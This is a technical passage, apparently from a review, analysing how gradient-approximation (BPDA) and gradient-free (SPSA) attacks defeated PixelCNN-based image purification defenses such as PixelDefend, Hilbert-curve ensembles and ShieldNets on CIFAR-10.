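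Running the real purifier also lets BPDA take the classifier's gradient at the purified image, which is the one the classifier will receive. A purified color value can differ from the attacked one by up to 16, and the gradient may point in different directions at the two images. If changing one pixel makes PixelDefend choose different values further down the image, the identity gradient does not predict those changes, but the next iteration takes the gradient at the new purified image, which includes them.

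Athalye and colleagues report that replacing the purifier with the identity in both the forward and backward passes was "completely ineffective" against PixelDefend. They give no accuracy for this attack, and the phrase is stronger than Song and colleagues' figures suggest, since attacks on the classifier alone had lowered accuracy from 85% to 46%. Athalye and colleagues may mean that their attack did no better than those.

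### How good the approximation is for PixelDefend

The staircase is an easy test because it moves a value by at most 2, while the attacker can move it by 8. PixelDefend can move a value by 16. With r = 16 and h = 16, the formula allows an average slope between −1 and 3, so a purified value's closeness to its input does not alone guarantee that it rises when the input does.

Under PixelDefend's algorithm, raising an input value never lowers its purified value as long as the earlier pixels stay the same. Raising the input by 1 removes the lowest value from the allowed range and adds a new highest one, except near 0 and 255, where one end of the range stays fixed. Either the most probable value in the range stays the same, or a higher value replaces it. An attack that uses the identity gradient may therefore change an input value without changing its purified value, but the direct effect is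 never in the opposite direction.

Many purified pixels probably do not change in response to the attacker's perturbation. If the PixelCNN's most probable value is within 8 of the clean value, it stays in the allowed range whatever an attacker with a budget of 8 does, so PixelDefend always chooses it. When the probabilities have a single peak, the attacker has partial control if the most probable value is between 8 and 24 from the clean value, and full control if it is further away. The attacker therefore has the most control where the PixelCNN predicts the photograph badly.

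The attacker loses little by changing unresponsive pixels, because the budget limits each value separately. A wasted change to one value leaves the full budget for the others, and it may even help later if a change elsewhere shifts the PixelCNN's prediction.

The more serious error is that the identity leaves out the effect of each purified value on later ones. A single switch can change the context for every later prediction, and some of the resulting changes will help the classifier. But PGD can still make progress if more of the total effect goes in the right direction than in the wrong one. In the linear example from the background section, an attacker with a budget of 8 who gets every sign right raises the weighted sum by 24,576 times the average weight m. With equal weights, getting only 60% of the signs right still raises it by about 4,915m, roughly eleven times the typical effect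 of random signs. The attack then repeats the calculation at the new purified image. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients because each step is only approximately correct.

This makes the attack's success plausible but does not prove that it had to succeed. The theory of straight-through estimators does not guarantee success in general either. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (2019) analyzes a small network with on-off units. Replacing the units' derivative with that of a ReLU, a function that is zero for negative inputs and the identity for positive ones, gives a direction that reduces the expected training loss, but replacing it with the derivative of the identity does not. This result shows that the choice of stand-in matters, although it concerns training a network's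 weights, and a purifier is far more like the identity than an on-off unit is.

Later experiments on other purifiers indicate when replacing the gradient with the identity works. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested neural networks that purify photographs by compressing and reconstructing them. The table gives the percent accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for an attack budget of 8. In the last column, the attack uses the gradient of a second network trained to imitate the purifier.

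| Purifier | No attack | Classifier alone | Purifier's own gradient | Identity gradient | Learned stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 79 | 27 | 79 | 3 | 0 |
| HiFiC | 62 | 57 | 7 | 32 | 8 |
| CRDR, high realism | 62 | 57 | 24 | 51 | 27 |

Hyperprior shows the same pattern as PixelDefend, but more clearly. An attack using its real gradient has no effect, and one using random noise instead does about as well. Using the identity as the gradient lowers accuracy to 3%. HiFiC and CRDR are trained to fill in realistic detail that compression removed, so their output depends on the input in a more complicated way. Their real gradients are usable in an attack, and the identity is a much weaker substitute.

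Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, found a similar limit for diffusion purifiers. They built identity-gradient attacks with a budget of 4 against one such purifier and tested the resulting images on other defenses. The classifier misclassified 78% of the images after a simple averaging filter but only 16% after DiffPure, a diffusion purifier. They explain that filters change a clean image very little, while diffusion purifiers alter its structure.

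High accuracy under an identity-gradient attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness for a purifier that changes images substantially. The attack is still a common test, and *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses it to evaluate a new purifier. PixelDefend's result is easier to interpret because the attack succeeded, which shows that the defense is vulnerable even without an explanation of why the gradients were good enough.

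### What the 9% means

Athalye and colleagues measured 9% accuracy under attack for a wide ResNet that labels 95% of clean images correctly without any defense. The corresponding accuracy under attack in PixelDefend's original tables is 46%.

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The attack did more than reduce the system to guessing. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label and can use each image's true label to choose how to change it, so a fully successful attack gives 0%, as PGD did against Song and colleagues' undefended ResNet. At 9%, the attack failed on about one image in eleven. A system that ignored its input and chose labels at random would keep about 10% accuracy under any such attack, so PixelDefend offered no more protection than random guessing.

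The attack failed on 9% of the images, but it followed approximate gradients, so another method might find adversarial examples for some of them.

The 46% and the 9% came from systems with different classifiers, and Athalye and colleagues had to build their own version of PixelDefend, though both groups started from PixelCNN++. A poor copy could have made the defense look weaker than it was. Athalye and colleagues said in a conference talk that they had guarded against this by first reproducing each defense's original results under the original attacks. They also showed their findings to the defenses' authors, published their code, and in their acknowledgments thanked Yang Song for discussions. Implementation differences are very unlikely to account for a drop of 37 points.

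The 9% result refutes Song and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples for the combined system were hard to find in general. It doesn't contradict the 46% in their table, which describes attacks that used only the classifier, while BPDA also requires running the PixelCNN.

### Adding adversarial training

PixelDefend's best published results combined purification with adversarial training, so an attack that breaks PixelDefend on an ordinary classifier might still fail against the combination. Athalye and colleagues therefore also tested PixelDefend in front of a classifier adversarially trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. They report that the combination was no more robust than the adversarially trained classifier alone, which had 47% accuracy under attack.

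They did not test the system behind Song and colleagues' 70% result, which combined FGSM adversarial training with adaptive PixelDefend. The classifier they chose is much stronger on its own than Song and colleagues' FGSM-trained network, which got nearly all of its apparent robustness to PGD at that budget from PixelDefend. If purification adds nothing against an attacker who takes it into account, the combined system should score well below 70%, though neither group measured this.

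Purification might also hurt an adversarially trained classifier. Mądry and colleagues trained theirs to tolerate changes of up to 8 per pixel value, but a purified value can be up to 24 away from the clean photograph. Some of the other defenses in the study did reduce robustness. For example, adversarial training combined with thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a string of zeros and ones, was less robust than adversarial training alone.

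### The warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest a defense is obfuscating its gradients:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

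The first is the most interesting for PixelDefend. An iterative attack can do everything a one-step attack can and then improve on it, so it should win clearly. It did against Song and colleagues' undefended ResNet, but the difference disappeared once they added PixelDefend. The accuracies below are in percent:

| System and attack | Budget 2 | Budget 8 | Budget 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, FGSM | 33 | 15 | 11 |
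| ResNet, PGD | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet with PixelDefend, FGSM | 73 | 46 | 24 |
| ResNet with PixelDefend, PGD | 71 | 46 | 25 |

This sign of obfuscated gradients does not strictly apply here, because it assumes that both attacks target the system under test. Song and colleagues used good gradients, but computed them for the classifier alone and then purified the resulting images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had found that multi-step attacks transfer somewhat less well to other models than one-step attacks do. A purified classifier is in effect another model, so the extra steps may have fitted the images too closely to the unpurified one. The tie therefore shows that the attacks were poorly matched to the defense, but does not by itself show that PixelDefend obfuscates gradients.

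Something like the second sign had already appeared in the failed unrolled attack, and Song and colleagues reported no test of the third. For the fourth, they tried one random change per image, which left accuracy at 82% to 84%. The check that Athalye and colleagues describe takes 100,000 or more samples, and purifying 100,000 samples for a single image would take almost eight hours at 3.6 purifications per second.

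The evidence on the fifth sign is mixed. PGD became more successful as the budget grew, but accuracy stayed at 80% under DeepFool and 78% under CW for every budget. This flat accuracy again reflects the attacks more than the gradients, because DeepFool and CW look for the smallest successful change and so don't benefit from a larger budget.

Researchers still run these checks. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) attacks two purifiers that protect AI agents reading web-shop pages. Running more iterations lowered accuracy by a further 2.5 points for the first purifier and 15 for the second, so the original attack on the second had stopped too early. Raising the perturbation budget to 128 reduced accuracy only to 30% and 35% on a sample of ten pages. An attacker with that budget can turn the whole page gray, so by Athalye and colleagues' standard, a stronger attack should be possible.

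### The other defenses at ICLR 2018

ICLR accepted 13 papers on defenses that year. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine that claimed robustness to white-box attackers without a mathematical proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The table gives the accuracy they measured for each. The datasets and attack limits differ, so the figures can't be used to rank the defenses.

| Defense | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
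|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as JPEG compression | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
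| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Athalye and colleagues count the first six as completely circumvented and Defense-GAN, which purifies images in a similar way but with a different image model, as partially circumvented. Local intrinsic dimensionality is a special case because it was proposed as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defense. Both defenses without obfuscated gradients train the classifier on adversarial examples and don't modify the input.

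Attacks using the identity gradient also defeated JPEG compression and three other input transformations in the study, so PixelDefend's PixelCNN gave it no special protection against an attack that works on much cruder purifiers. Other defenses required different methods, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen of the more recent defenses they broke, most of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks by their developers.

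## The gradient-free attack by Uesato and colleagues

BPDA replaces the purifier's gradient with a guess, so its success depends on how good the guess is. At about the same time, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used an attack that makes no assumption about how the purifier works. It estimates a gradient from the classifier's scores on many slightly altered inputs. With a perturbation budget of 8, it lowered the accuracy of a PixelDefend system on CIFAR-10 to 10%. One of the four authors, Aaron van den Oord, had led the work that introduced the PixelCNN.

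### Adversarial risk and obscurity

Uesato and colleagues begin by separating what a defense should achieve from what researchers measure. Let h(x) be the label that the whole system gives to image x. If every mistake counts equally, the adversarial risk is

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathbb{1}[h(x') \ne y]\Big]$$

This is the share of test images for which at least one permitted change leads to a wrong label. Nobody can compute it exactly for a large network, because the maximum runs over too many images. Researchers instead choose an attack A, which turns each test image into one candidate A(x, y), and measure a surrogate:

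$$\hat{R}_A = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\mathbb{1}[h(A(x,y)) \ne y]\big]$$

The surrogate can never exceed R, since an attack can miss adversarial examples but can't find ones that don't exist. Ordinary test error becomes more accurate with more test images, but this gap remains however many images the researchers use. Uesato and colleagues call the gap the system's obscurity to the attack:

$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(A) = R - \hat{R}_A$$

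Obscurity to an attack A is as hard to compute as R, but a better attack B gives a lower bound on it, because R is at least as large as the surrogate for B. If a system keeps 75% accuracy under A and 10% under B, its obscurity to A is at least 65 percentage points.

The definition suggests that researchers can ask, before running any experiment, whether an attack would find adversarial examples if they existed. An attack on the classifier alone often would not, even with unlimited computing time, because it optimizes the wrong function. Uesato and colleagues demonstrated this with the High-level Guided Denoiser, a purifier that had won a competition on adversarial defenses. When they attacked only the classifier, with a budget of 2, the defense kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet. Because the denoiser is a differentiable network, they could also run PGD on the denoiser and classifier together,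 and accuracy fell to 0%.

### How SPSA estimates a gradient

PixelDefend has no usable gradient, so Uesato and colleagues used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), a method from engineering. Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, describes uses such as timing traffic signals, where engineers can measure traffic flow but have no formula to differentiate.

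Let F(x) be the margin of the whole system on input x, computed after purification: the true label's score minus the highest score of any other label. The attack tries to make F negative. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random direction v by setting each of the 3,072 entries to +1 or −1 with equal probability.
2. Run the purifier and classifier on x + δv and x − δv, where δ is a small number.
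3. Divide the difference between the two margins by 2δ, and multiply the result by v.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for n directions and average the results.
5. Move x in the direction that the average predicts will lower F.
6. Move any value that has left the budget back to its limit.

Steps 1 to 4 compute

$$\hat{\nabla} F(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{F(x+\delta v_k) - F(x-\delta v_k)}{2\delta}\; v_k$$

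The formula works because a small change along v alters F by the sum of the effects of all the individual changes. After the multiplication by v, entry i of a single estimate is approximately

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} + \sum_{j \ne i} v_i v_j \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_j}$$

The first term is the slope the attacker wants. Each product v_i v_j is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the other terms average to zero.

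Take an image with only three values and a current margin of 2.0. Suppose that raising the values by one unit changes the margin by 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 respectively. The attacker does not know these slopes. With δ = 1, the four possible directions (not counting their opposites, which give the same estimates) lead to these measurements:

| Direction v | F(x + v) | F(x − v) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
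| (+1, +1, +1) | 2.2 | 1.8 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
| (+1, +1, −1) | 2.0 | 2.0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (+1, −1, +1) | 2.6 | 1.4 | (0.6, −0.6, 0.6) |
| (+1, −1, −1) | 2.4 | 1.6 | (0.4, −0.4, −0.4) |
| Average | | | (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) |

The average of the rows equals the slopes exactly, although no single row does. It is exact only because each direction appears once; with random draws, the average would come close. A step of −10 times the average changes the three values by −3, +2 and −1 and lowers the margin to 0.6. A second step lowers the margin to −0.8, which makes the label wrong, and no value has moved by more than 6 in total.

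The attacker needs only the final scores, so an argmax or thousands of steps inside the purifier make no difference. The measurements also cover a finite distance, whereas a true gradient describes only infinitesimal changes. For example, the staircase purifier from the previous section has zero slope at 117, but with δ = 2, SPSA would compare the outputs for 119 and 115, which are 120 and 116, and estimate a slope of 1.

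Spall's theory assumes a smooth function, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that its conditions for convergence do not hold exactly in their setting. An attack doesn't need a convergence guarantee, though, because anyone can check whether the classifier mislabels the image it produces.

### The number of evaluations

A single estimate is almost pure noise for a real image. If all 3,072 slopes have the same size, the noise in each estimated slope is typically √3071 ≈ 55 times as large as the slope. Averaging over 4,096 directions divides the noise by 64. The noise is then slightly smaller than the slope, and about 88% of the estimated slopes have the correct sign.

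Uesato and colleagues used a batch size of 8,192. In their implementation for CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, the batch size is the number of evaluated inputs, so 8,192 corresponds to 4,096 directions. They allowed up to 100 steps, or 819,200 purifications per image. At the 3.6 purifications per second that Song and colleagues reported, a full run would take 63 hours for one image, compared with 28 seconds for 100 iterations of BPDA. Runs could end early if the margin fell below −5, and many attacks in the study took fewer than ten steps, but even ten steps would take more than six hours at that speed.

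SPSA usually needs fewer evaluations than changing one value at a time, which takes two evaluations per value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 image. At a batch size of 8,192, SPSA therefore saves no evaluations per step on CIFAR-10. It does save them on larger images, and the attacker can choose a smaller batch.

Too small a batch can make an undefended network look robust. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA for up to 300 steps against an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with a budget of 2. The network kept 29% accuracy with a batch size of 256, 2% with 2,048, and 0% with 8,192. Natural evolution strategies, a similar method that draws its directions from a normal distribution, gave almost the same results. A method that adjusts one coordinate at a time still left 10% accuracy at the largest batch size.

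### The result on PixelDefend

Uesato and colleagues first attacked the classifier alone with FGSM, which they treated as the strongest of the original attacks of this kind. Their PixelDefend system kept 75% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8. They then attacked the whole system with SPSA, which lowered its accuracy to 10%.

The 75% is higher than Song and colleagues' figures, and Uesato and colleagues say that exact values may differ between implementations. The higher starting accuracy makes the drop look larger, but it doesn't affect the accuracy that remained under SPSA, which is more important.

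That number comes from 100 test images, whereas Uesato and colleagues used 1,000 for the other defenses, because attacking PixelDefend took so much computation. With 10 correct labels out of 100, the accuracy over the full test set could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%, which is still far below 75%. The true robust accuracy may also be lower than the measured one, since Uesato and colleagues expected that a search using more computation might find further adversarial examples. They describe the amount of computation PixelDefend requires as a form of obscurity.

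The system they attacked also used a different purifier from the original. Running the greedy algorithm hundreds of thousands of times per image was impractical, so they used gradient descent to make each image more probable. This purifier's output probably changes more smoothly with its input than the output of a series of argmax choices, which would make SPSA's estimates more reliable. The 10% figure is therefore direct evidence about purifying with a PixelCNN in general, but only indirect evidence about the greedy algorithm.

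### Optimizing the likelihood with gradients

Song and colleagues had attributed the failure of their L-BFGS-B runs to the PixelCNN's "rugged gradient landscape", which should have made this substitute purifier fail too. But Uesato and colleagues found that gradient descent could raise the likelihood when they replaced the 256-way softmax with the mixture of logistic distributions from PixelCNN++, so that the model treated pixel values as continuous.

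The form of the output matters because a pixel value affects an image's probability in two ways. It selects one of the model's predicted probabilities at its own position, and it influences the predictions for later positions. With a softmax, the first effect is a lookup in a list of 256 numbers, which has no derivative. Unless the programmer supplies a substitute, the gradient includes only the second effect, so nothing in it moves a value toward the model's prediction from earlier pixels. With a logistic mixture, both effects have derivatives. For a single component with center 128 and width 2, moving a value from 140 to 139 makes it about 1.6 times as probable, and the gradient points toward the lower value. Song and colleagues do not say how they handled the lookup, so this may or may not be why their runs failed.

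Other researchers have had mixed results with the continuous version. *Solving Inverse Computational Imaging Problems using Deep Pixel-level Prior* (2018) uses the gradient of a PixelCNN++ with respect to the image to help reconstruct pictures from indirect measurements. But *Autoregressive Models* (2019) reports that gradient descent on a PixelCNN++ likelihood made every test image noisier, including real MNIST digits, which went from 0.6 to 7 bits per dimension in a few steps. MNIST may be an especially hard case because most of its pixels are exactly black and the model can predict them with near certainty, so even a small step away from black sharply lowers the likelihood. *Parallel and Flexible Sampling from Autoregressive Models via Langevin Dynamics* (2021) smooths the model's distribution before following its gradients.

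The surface's ruggedness thus depends on the output layer, the data and the optimizer, so the failed runs on a softmax model do not show that gradients are useless for PixelCNNs in general.

### A check on an adversarially trained network

Because an attack that broke every system would reveal little about PixelDefend in particular, Uesato and colleagues also ran SPSA on a network adversarially trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, which they did not expect to be obscure. At a budget of 8, the network kept 47% accuracy under PGD and 51% under SPSA. Only 0.2% of the images withstood PGD but not SPSA.

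So SPSA is slightly weaker than PGD when good gradients are available, as expected from a noisy estimate. Its success against PixelDefend is therefore not explained by it being a stronger attack in general. The comparison is also mild evidence that the adversarially trained network's 47% is not due to misleading gradients. Later papers have also used SPSA to check for misleading gradients, including *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019).

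### Comparing the two successful attacks

Athalye and colleagues released their results while Uesato and colleagues were finishing their own manuscript, and both works appeared at the 2018 International Conference on Machine Learning. The two teams had built different versions of PixelDefend and attacked them in different ways:

| | Identity-gradient attack (BPDA) | SPSA attack |
|---|---|---|
| Purifier | Greedy choice among 256 probabilities | Gradient descent on a continuous likelihood |
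| Source of the gradient | Classifier's gradient at the purified image | Scores of the whole system |
| Access needed | Classifier's weights and a working purifier | Outputs only |
| Test images | Full test set | 100 |
| Accuracy at a budget of 8 | 9% | 10% |

The two accuracies are so close partly by luck, since the second comes from a small sample. More importantly, both are near or below the 10% expected from random guessing. An error in one team's code could hardly explain both results. Their agreement also makes it unlikely that the weakness is specific to one purification algorithm, or that BPDA succeeded only because of some peculiarity of the identity gradient. The simplest explanation is that an attacker who takes the purifier into account can still find most adversarial examples, even when the defense moves each image to a more probable neighbor.

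Neither team attacked Song and colleagues' own code and trained models, and neither reported results for Fashion MNIST or for adaptive PixelDefend. Uesato and colleagues deliberately studied each defense on its own, evading the detector and defeating the purifier in separate experiments. Neither team showed that a single image could do both.

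## Two later PixelCNN defenses: Hilbert scanning and ShieldNets

The year after the two successful attacks on PixelDefend, two groups published new purifiers that still used a PixelCNN. One changed the order in which the PixelCNN processes pixels, and the other changed how it is trained.

### Following a Hilbert curve

Bai, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Hilbert-based Generative Defense for Adversarial Examples*, argue that raster order suits images poorly because the last pixel of one row and the first pixel of the next are consecutive in the sequence but lie at opposite edges of the image. They replace raster order with a Hilbert curve, which visits every pixel of a square image once and always moves to an adjacent pixel.

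To build the curve, one divides the square into four quadrants and visits them in a U shape. One then divides each quadrant in the same way, turning the smaller U's so that each ends next to where the following one begins. The width must be a power of two, and a CIFAR-10 image, 32 pixels wide, needs five rounds of division. On a 4×4 image, the two orders number the pixels like this:

| Raster order | Hilbert order |
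|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 15, 16 |
| 5, 6, 7, 8 | 4, 3, 14, 13 |
| 9, 10, 11, 12 | 5, 8, 9, 12 |
| 13, 14, 15, 16 | 6, 7, 10, 11 |

The Hilbert curve finishes each block before moving to the next, which keeps most neighboring pixels close together in the sequence. A 32×32 image divides into 64 blocks of 4×4 pixels, and each block occupies 16 consecutive positions, so at least 77% of neighboring pairs are no more than 15 positions apart. In raster order, only the horizontal neighbors, which are half of the pairs, are that close. Vertical neighbors are 32 positions apart.

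This places some of the remaining pairs much farther apart. In the 4×4 example, pixels 2 and 15 touch but are 13 positions apart, and in a 32×32 image the largest such gap is 853. The average gap between neighbors is a little larger along the Hilbert curve (19.6 positions) than in raster order (16.5).

It is also unclear why distance along the sequence should matter much to a PixelCNN. Its convolution windows are two-dimensional, so they include the pixel directly above the current one, even though it came 32 positions earlier. Bai and colleagues attribute their results to better modeling of the dependencies between pixels, but their Hilbert model assigns lower likelihood to test images than the pretrained PixelCNN++ they used for ordinary PixelDefend. It takes 3.4 bits per dimension, compared with 2.92, or roughly 1,500 extra bits per image. A worse density model could still be a better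 purifier, since the likelihood mostly reflects fine detail, but then something other than better modeling of the dependencies must explain the improvement.

The defense rearranges the pixels along the curve, runs PixelDefend's greedy algorithm with the same radius of 16, and puts the pixels back in place. In tests that appear to use attacks on the classifier alone, the change of order helped a little. Accuracy under PGD rose from 73% to 75% at a budget of 8 and from 56% to 64% at a budget of 16, while accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 8 fell from 79% to 78%. (The baseline here is much stronger than the original PixelDefend, which scored 46% under PGD at a budget of 8. It also labels 90% of clean images correctly both with and without purification, whereas Song and colleagues lost about seven points.)

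### Eight orientations and a vote

Rotating the image before scanning gives four different Hilbert orders, and flipping it first gives four more. The ensemble version purifies the image once in each order, classifies the eight results, and takes a vote. It then returns the purified image whose prediction is closest to the winning label. (The published pseudocode selects the image with the largest cross-entropy from the vote, which would be the one furthest from it, so this is presumably a slip.)

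Under PGD, the ensemble scored two percentage points higher than a single curve, reaching 77% at a budget of 8 and 66% at 16. A raster-order ensemble gained about as much over ordinary PixelDefend, one point at the smaller budget and three at the larger, so the benefit of voting in these tests doesn't depend on the Hilbert curve.

### Accuracy under BPDA

Bai and colleagues tested their defense against BPDA, a working attack on purifiers that Song and colleagues did not have. The second and third columns below show the results. Bai and colleagues counted an image that survived the whole attack as taking 20 iterations, so the last column gives the average without those images.

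| Defense | Accuracy | Average iterations | Average for images that the attack broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend | 15% | 11 | about 9 |
| One Hilbert curve | 39% | 14 | about 10 |
| Four curves | 49% | 16 | about 12 |
| Eight curves | 52% | 17 | about 14 |

The rise from 15% to 52% is less impressive because the attack was weak. It ran for at most 20 iterations, with a step size of 0.5, whereas Athalye and colleagues had used at least 100 iterations.

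The step size restricts the attack further. If every step moves a value by 0.5, as in PGD, 20 steps can move it by at most 10. An attacker would need 16 steps in the same direction to use a full budget of 8, and could not use a full budget of 16. The text gives the budget for this experiment as "8/16", but the results contain only one accuracy per defense, so the budget is uncertain.

Some of the gain probably comes from delaying the attack's success. As the ensemble grows, the attack takes longer to break the images it does break, and the average number of iterations moves toward the cutoff. The attack would presumably break more of the surviving images soon after iteration 20. Bai and colleagues plot the classifier's loss for a single image under attack, and the Hilbert version delays the sharp rise by six or seven iterations but doesn't prevent it. They recognize that the cutoff limits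 the average number of iterations and suggest that a longer attack might show a larger difference between the defenses. A longer attack might also bring the accuracies much closer together, which would take little computation to check for the single-curve version.

There is no BPDA result for the raster-order ensemble, so the increase from 39% to 52% could come from voting alone. It is also unclear which gradient the attack used against the ensemble. A vote has no useful derivative, but an attacker can take the classifier's gradient at each of the eight purified images and add them. The attack is described in one place as BPDA and in another as estimating gradients by sampling the defense's output, which would be a different method.

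A final variant picks one of the eight orders at random in each iteration. On the one image plotted, the loss went *down* during the attack. Since the attack is trying to raise the loss, this mostly indicates that its gradients were poor. Athalye and colleagues recommend a standard remedy for randomized defenses, expectation over transformation (EOT), which attacks the average over the random choices. If t is a random transformation of the image, then

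$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(t(x), y)\big]$$

so the attacker can average the gradients from several random draws at each step. Here there are only eight possible draws, and eight purifications would cover all of them.

### The theorem on greedy search

Bai and colleagues also state a theorem that greedy purification finds the clean image if and only if it gets the first pixel right. They add that the probability of this is at least 1/(2ε_attack), or 1/16 when ε_attack is 8.

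The proof assumes that images follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution with mean μ, and it defines the clean image as the most probable one, which for a Gaussian is μ itself. The most probable value for pixel i, given the values already chosen, is then

$$\hat{x}_i = \mu_i + c_i^{\top}\, \Sigma_{i-1}^{-1}\, (\hat{x}_{1:i-1} - \mu_{1:i-1})$$

where Σ_{i−1} is the covariance of the earlier pixels and c_i their covariance with pixel i. If the earlier pixels equal their means, the correction term is zero and pixel i equals its mean too. One correct pixel therefore leads to the next.

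The algebra is correct, but the theorem has little to do with purifying photographs. A distribution has only one mean, so the "clean image" is the same for a truck as for a frog. This is the mode image that Song and colleagues warned about. Each photograph could instead have its own Gaussian, but the purifier would then have to identify which photograph it had received.

The Gaussian assumption, which is far from true of real images, also removes the problem that makes greedy search unreliable. In the earlier two-pixel example, the best first choice led to a worse pair. That cannot happen with a Gaussian, because each pixel's most probable value on its own is also its value in the most probable image.

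The theorem's probability of 1/16 is odd even under its own assumptions. The greedy algorithm would choose μ₁ for the first pixel whenever that value is in range, which it always is with a radius of 16 and an attack budget of 8. The figure seems to come from treating the first pixel as a random guess within the attack budget, which would allow 17 values, not 16. The proof also doesn't use the Hilbert curve, so it applies equally to raster order and can't explain why one order would do better.

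### ShieldNets

*ShieldNets* (Theagarajan, Chen and colleagues, 2019) trains the PixelCNN with the classifier's loss, rather than separately from the classifier, so that it learns to produce images that the classifier labels correctly. For each input, the defense generates ten randomized versions and averages the outputs.

They call the theory behind this probabilistic adversarial robustness. The purifier should concentrate its probability on regions around the image where no adversarial examples lie. Theagarajan and Bhanu (2021), in *Privacy Preserving Defense For Black Box Classifiers Against On-Line Adversarial Attacks*, write the objective of such a purifier as

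$$L_{\text{def}} = \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim \pi(\cdot\,|\,X+\delta)}\big[L(X', y)\big]$$

Here δ is the attacker's change, drawn from some distribution p, and π is the purifier, which turns the attacked image X + δ into a random purified image X′. They prove a lower bound on this loss. The purifier reaches the bound if it always returns X + β₀, where β₀ is the permitted change that minimizes the classifier's loss on the true label.

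A purifier that did this would be hard to attack, but finding β₀ requires the clean image and its true label, and a system that had the label would not need a classifier. The theorem therefore describes an ideal and does not show how close a trained network can come to it. The objective also averages over attacks, whereas Mądry and colleagues' formula for adversarial training uses the worst one. A purifier can therefore have a low average loss over the attacks it trained on and still fail on one designed for it later.

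On CIFAR-10 with an attack budget of 16, ShieldNets was 70.52% accurate against FGSM and 68.86% against BIM, the attack called PGD above. PixelDefend had scored 24% and 25% with an ordinary ResNet.

The main text of *ShieldNets* reports neither BPDA nor EOT, although both were available by then. Its accuracies therefore deserve the same caution as PixelDefend's original ones. The natural test for a randomized purifier combines the two attacks by purifying the image several times, taking the classifier's gradient at each result, and applying the average to the input. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) uses this combination as its adaptive attack.

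Even that test can be too weak. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-examined a defense that applies a random series of image transformations and found that its developers had overestimated its robustness. They had tested it with BPDA, using networks trained to imitate the transformations. This attack was weaker than one that simply used the identity gradient, and exact gradients, where they existed, worked better still.

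### How much knowledge of the defense helps

The closest thing to an adaptive test of ShieldNets is in the 2021 follow-up by Theagarajan and Bhanu, who also co-wrote the ShieldNets paper. In their larger system, a detector first checks whether an image looks adversarial. If it does, several purifiers process it separately, the system averages their results, and the detector checks the average. This repeats for a few rounds, after which the system rejects any image that still looks adversarial.

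The CIFAR-10 version combined ShieldNets and PixelDefend with MagNet, which purifies images with an autoencoder. The table gives the time needed to make 50 successful PGD attacks with a budget of about 26 on two graphics cards.

| What the attacker knows about | Time for 50 attacks |
|---|---|
| None of the defense | 34 hours |
| PixelDefend | 25 hours |
| ShieldNets | 14 hours |
| PixelDefend and ShieldNets | 8.25 hours |
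| The detector | 10 minutes |
| The detector, if every image is purified at least once | 31 hours |
| Everything | 6 minutes |

An attacker with full knowledge needs about seven seconds per attack. Theagarajan and Bhanu respond that such an attacker violates their assumptions, which they openly describe as "security through obscurity".

An attacker who knows the detector can make an image that it accepts as clean, and the system then skips purification, much as adaptive PixelDefend does for probable images. The six-minute result therefore does not prove that the purifiers themselves are that weak. Testing that would require an attacker with full knowledge of a system that always purifies, and the table has no such row. It does show that knowing the two PixelCNN purifiers cuts the time to about a quarter.

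The other evidence in the follow-up comes from attacks computed against the undefended classifier, with the images purified afterward. These include SPSA, limited to 1,000 queries per image. The 61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence of how the full system would do under an attack like that of Uesato and colleagues. In tests on German traffic signs with a budget of 26, ShieldNets was 5 to 10 points more accurate than PixelDefend, a far smaller lead than the 44 to 46 points in the 2019 comparison. The dataset, the classifiers and the repeated purification all differ, so it is hard to say which gap is more typical.

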